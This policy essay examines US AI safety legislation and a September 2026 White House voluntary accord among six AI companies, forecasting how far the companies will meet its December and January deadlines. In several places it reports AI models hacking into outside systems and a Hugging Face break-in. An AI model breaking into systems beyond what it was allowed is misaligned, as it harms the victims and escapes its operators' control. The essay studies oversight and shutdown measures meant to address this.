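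- set baseline safety standards itself, instead of leaving them to companies
- require independent testing throughout training, development and release
- order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency
- cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

These recommendations would supply both the inspectors and the power to stop a model, but they are not law. Newsom leaves office in January, and Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. This is probably the most credible regulatory threat in the United States for companies that want to avoid binding rules, but Congress could remove it with a federal override.

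The shutdown power needs more detail. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, published by Bureau of AI, a site about managing AI risks, notes that the published summaries don't specify what evidence would count as an emergency. An official might have to decide within hours, using information from the company subject to the order. Someone would also have to know how to switch off a model running in many data centres, and what else would stop working. A shutdown order won't stop thieves from running a model if they have already copied its weights.

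In Congress, the main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size, including safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. That version would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. According to Bureau of AI, a November revision made the national rules a minimum that states could exceed. It also added an Office of AI Security and civil penalties, and extended reporting to near misses and deception by models. Outside verifiers would reportedly get guaranteed access inside companies. Such a law might well have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53 may not have covered.

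Three other House members published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November, which would give the government emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Neither bill had become law by then, and the House had been slow even with less ambitious proposals. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

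The Senate came closer to letting the government block the release of unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would do so, give AI companies a legal duty of care, and override state AI laws. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations had stalled.

Senators also tried to pass bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects, so a failed attempt is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. John Kennedy, a Republican, tried it in September with an AI Emergency Button Act and failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 29 September Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried it with the Artificial Intelligence Risk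 Management and Security Act, which would make reviews of advanced AI mandatory. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. On the same day, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

Warner's separate bill, the Secure AI Act, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a covered model at least 21 days before release. But King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the company wouldn't need the government's approval or have to fix anything the agency found. Even if the agency found a serious danger, the bill wouldn't give it the power to delay the release.

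### The case against mandates now

AI changes so quickly that rules can be out of date before they take effect. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, therefore supports compulsory transparency as a starting point but not detailed technical rules. The pace of change is a good reason not to write a particular test or computing threshold into law, but a much weaker reason not to give inspectors access or officials an emergency power, since neither depends on current technology.

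Industry groups worry about cost. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns that the California and New York laws could push innovation elsewhere. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that differing state rules are costly and confusing and that a federal law should replace them. So far the state laws are similar enough that a company could probably use much of the same paperwork for all of them, although audits and reporting deadlines differ. Londono's argument favours one national mandate over several state ones, and is a reason to have no mandate only if Congress overrides the state laws without replacing them.

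The lack of agreed measurements is a more serious objection. A regulator that can't measure danger may approve unsafe models because the paperwork is in order, and the public may then trust those models more than it should. The regulator could also block a harmless model on a guess. Tokyo collected emissions reports from its large sites for eight years before it made cuts compulsory. California's AI developers started filing reports in 2026, so at Tokyo's pace the state would set its first limits in 2034. Eight years is a very long time in AI, and regulators will learn little in that time if companies keep deciding what to measure.

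Waiting to legislate also exposes companies to legal risk. After Anthropic and OpenAI backed a slower pace of development in September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action. Lau and colleagues report that it accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking competition law by coordinating the slowdown. The case may fail, but a company's lawyers have to take it seriously before the company agrees to any joint pause. If a law required the pause, companies would not need to agree on it with their rivals.

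## Judging the September 2026 White House accord before its results are in

Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Nobody knows yet what it will achieve, so this is a good time to define success. The companies will probably meet most of the deadlines they agreed to in December, because those cover easy steps such as hiring an auditor. They have set no date for finishing an audit or for fixing what it finds.

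### What the companies signed

The accord is one page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it says companies should have if they train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended), cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways
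- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the auditors and the staff, and makes sure the company fixes problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the four layers includes a threshold at which a company must stop training or hold back a model, so the accord is weaker on this point than the Seoul commitments of 2024.

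The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Both had signed the 2023 White House commitments. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, so one of the signatories largely wrote the accord.

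President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he told reporters the companies understood they had to police themselves, and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The phrase "morally binding" has no legal force. The accord creates no regulatory requirements and sets no penalties, and at first it had no dates.

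### The December deadlines

On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five steps. The table turns each step into a yes-or-no question.

| Deadline | Question to ask of each company | Public evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Does it have an internal team that monitors model safety? | The name of the team's head and a description of its powers |
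| 31 December 2026 | Has it hired an outside auditor? | The auditor's name and the scope of its work, confirmed by the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Has it announced a roadmap and timeline for technical controls? | The roadmap, with dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Does it have minimum internal standards for those controls? | The text of the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Has an independent board committee met to review compliance? | The date of the meeting and the members who attended |

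The accord's wording is loose. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January. A company that tries and fails has still met that commitment. The January standards are rules for the controls, and a company could adopt them before the controls work.

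Some companies could also answer yes without doing anything new. OpenAI already had a Safety Advisory Group with a board committee above it, and Anthropic already sent some of its Risk Reports to outside experts. For each yes, an observer should ask what the company has added since 28 September.

These five questions are all about activity. Questions about results are harder to answer, and the companies have agreed no deadline for any of them:

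| Question to ask of each company | Public evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Has the auditor finished an audit? | A signed and dated report |
| Can outsiders read the findings? | A published report that shows where the company removed text |
| Did the auditor test the controls, or only read about them? | The report's account of its methods |
| Has the company fixed what the auditor found? | A follow-up report by the same auditor |
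| Has a finding changed or delayed a training run or a release? | An announcement that names the finding |

If all six companies meet every deadline, they will score 30 out of 30 on the first table but could still score 0 out of 30 on the second. A company can complete an audit without the public learning much, because under the four layers, the auditor's report goes to the board and no one is required to publish it.

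Whether a company acts on safety warnings matters more than whether it has a team to give them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team would not have helped if executives had ignored it too. To address this, the accord makes the board committee responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed, but outsiders will find it hard to see whether the committee does so.

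The most direct result would be fewer break-ins by AI models, but a simple count could mislead. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the task force's plan for a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems early. A rise in reports in early 2027 could mean that models are behaving worse or that companies are noticing and admitting more problems. If a victim discovered a break-in before the AI company did, that would be much clearer evidence that the controls had failed.

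### The case for the accord

Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, argues that fixed rules could quickly become outdated and have unintended consequences. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), he and other officials also believe that outside audits and reports to the board carry serious consequences under securities law, which could rival government oversight. Presumably, directors could be sued if they received a written warning and then let the company tell investors that all was well.

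That is a better argument than "morally binding", but it mainly protects investors. A shareholder can sue over a hidden danger that lowers the share price, but a hospital that a model breaks into can't sue on those grounds. The pressure is also greater at Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, which are publicly traded, than at OpenAI, which has delayed its stock market listing. If written findings create legal risk, a company's lawyers may also prefer an auditor who puts little in writing.

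Kupor's worry about obsolete rules is reasonable for specific tests, but a duty to hire an auditor and publish the findings wouldn't go out of date so quickly. The administration's best practical argument may be speed. The first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing, while New York's climate regulations are long overdue.

The companies have made modest claims for the accord. Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both called it "a start". Zuckerberg said the whole industry could agree on it, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* quotes Amodei as saying that "we can win safely" if the companies work with the president. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

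Outside experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of trusting self-policing so much after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

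### The accord and the six conditions

The accord clearly meets only one of the six conditions for a useful pledge, control over what is promised. A company needs nobody's permission to hire an auditor or call a board meeting. Preventing models from accidentally hacking anything is harder, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all failed to do so this year. Good audits may also be hard to get. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

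The accord partly meets the criterion that data should come from outside the pledger. An outside auditor is an improvement on a company's account of itself, but each company hires its own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the question is fair. Government testers could provide a second opinion, and companies already submit some models to them voluntarily. But officials at the federal testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

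Apart from its dates, the accord sets no measurable outcome. It doesn't define an acceptable level of risk or set a target for reducing incidents. In this respect it resembles Responsible Care more than the 33/50 programme.

The accord has almost no entry conditions. An executive could join by signing a page at the White House, and Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking or had previously promised some of the steps. The December deadlines make up for this a little, but the White House has not announced what will happen to a signatory that misses one.

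Companies can leave the accord without formal penalty, though doing so could be more awkward than leaving a climate network. The task force's leaders warned AI companies in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They named no punishment, but companies will remember June's export controls on two of Anthropic's models. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the task force. His agency can act against companies that deceive consumers, so advertising an audit that never took place would be riskier than quietly giving up on one.

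The last condition, a credible regulatory threat, looks weak at the federal level. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and Open Magazine describes the administration as considering this. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, on the day of the signing, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick with self-regulation.

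The accord may have made a law less likely, as Segerson and Miceli's model would suggest. The idea for the accord came out of a conversation with the leader of the chamber that would have to pass such a law. That is a reason not to count the clause about future laws as much of a threat, though it doesn't show anyone's motives.

### What to expect by February 2027

If the climate record is a guide, the six companies will announce most of the steps they promised, publish little that outsiders can check, and stay quiet about anything they miss. The chances below are rough judgements.

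| By 28 February 2027 | Chance |
|---|---|
| At least five of the six companies say that they have hired an outside auditor | 85% |
| All six publish their minimum standards in full | 10% |
| At least one company announces that it missed a deadline | 10% |
| At least one company publishes a complete audit carried out under the accord | 5% |
| At least one company delays a model and gives such an audit as the reason | 3% |

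The 85% is high because hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size, and it would be easy to notice if one of the six hadn't hired one. All six had also published a safety framework by December 2025, as they had promised in Seoul. The figure for admitting a missed deadline is low because many companies quietly dropped their 2020 climate targets instead of reporting a failure.

The lack of a published audit in February would be weak evidence of failure. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have had only 59 days by the end of February, which is not long to examine a frontier AI company. It would be fairer to check whether the company has announced when the audit will finish and whether it will publish the result. If it has announced neither by the summer, the audit should count only as activity.

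The best evidence against this pessimistic forecast would be an audit that criticised the company paying for it, especially if the company published the audit and then changed its plans. The task force could also publish a list of which companies had met each deadline, which the Covenant of Mayors never did for its members' 2020 emissions targets. If the task force recommended compulsory audits by the end of its 120-day term, around 12 February, that would show that the threat of regulation was stronger than it looks now. If a signatory left or the companies postponed the January deadlines, the forecast would have been too optimistic.

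Even if all six companies do everything on time, the accord might deserve little of the credit, because some of them were already moving in this direction. Two weeks before the signing, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) described talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body that would test models before release. In July, Illinois had also made yearly audits compulsory.

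Microsoft and Amazon offer a rough comparison with the signatories. If they also hire outside auditors by February, the signatories would probably have done so without the accord. If neither does, the accord may have made a difference. But two companies are far too few to rule out other reasons, and companies already planning audits would have been the most eager to sign.
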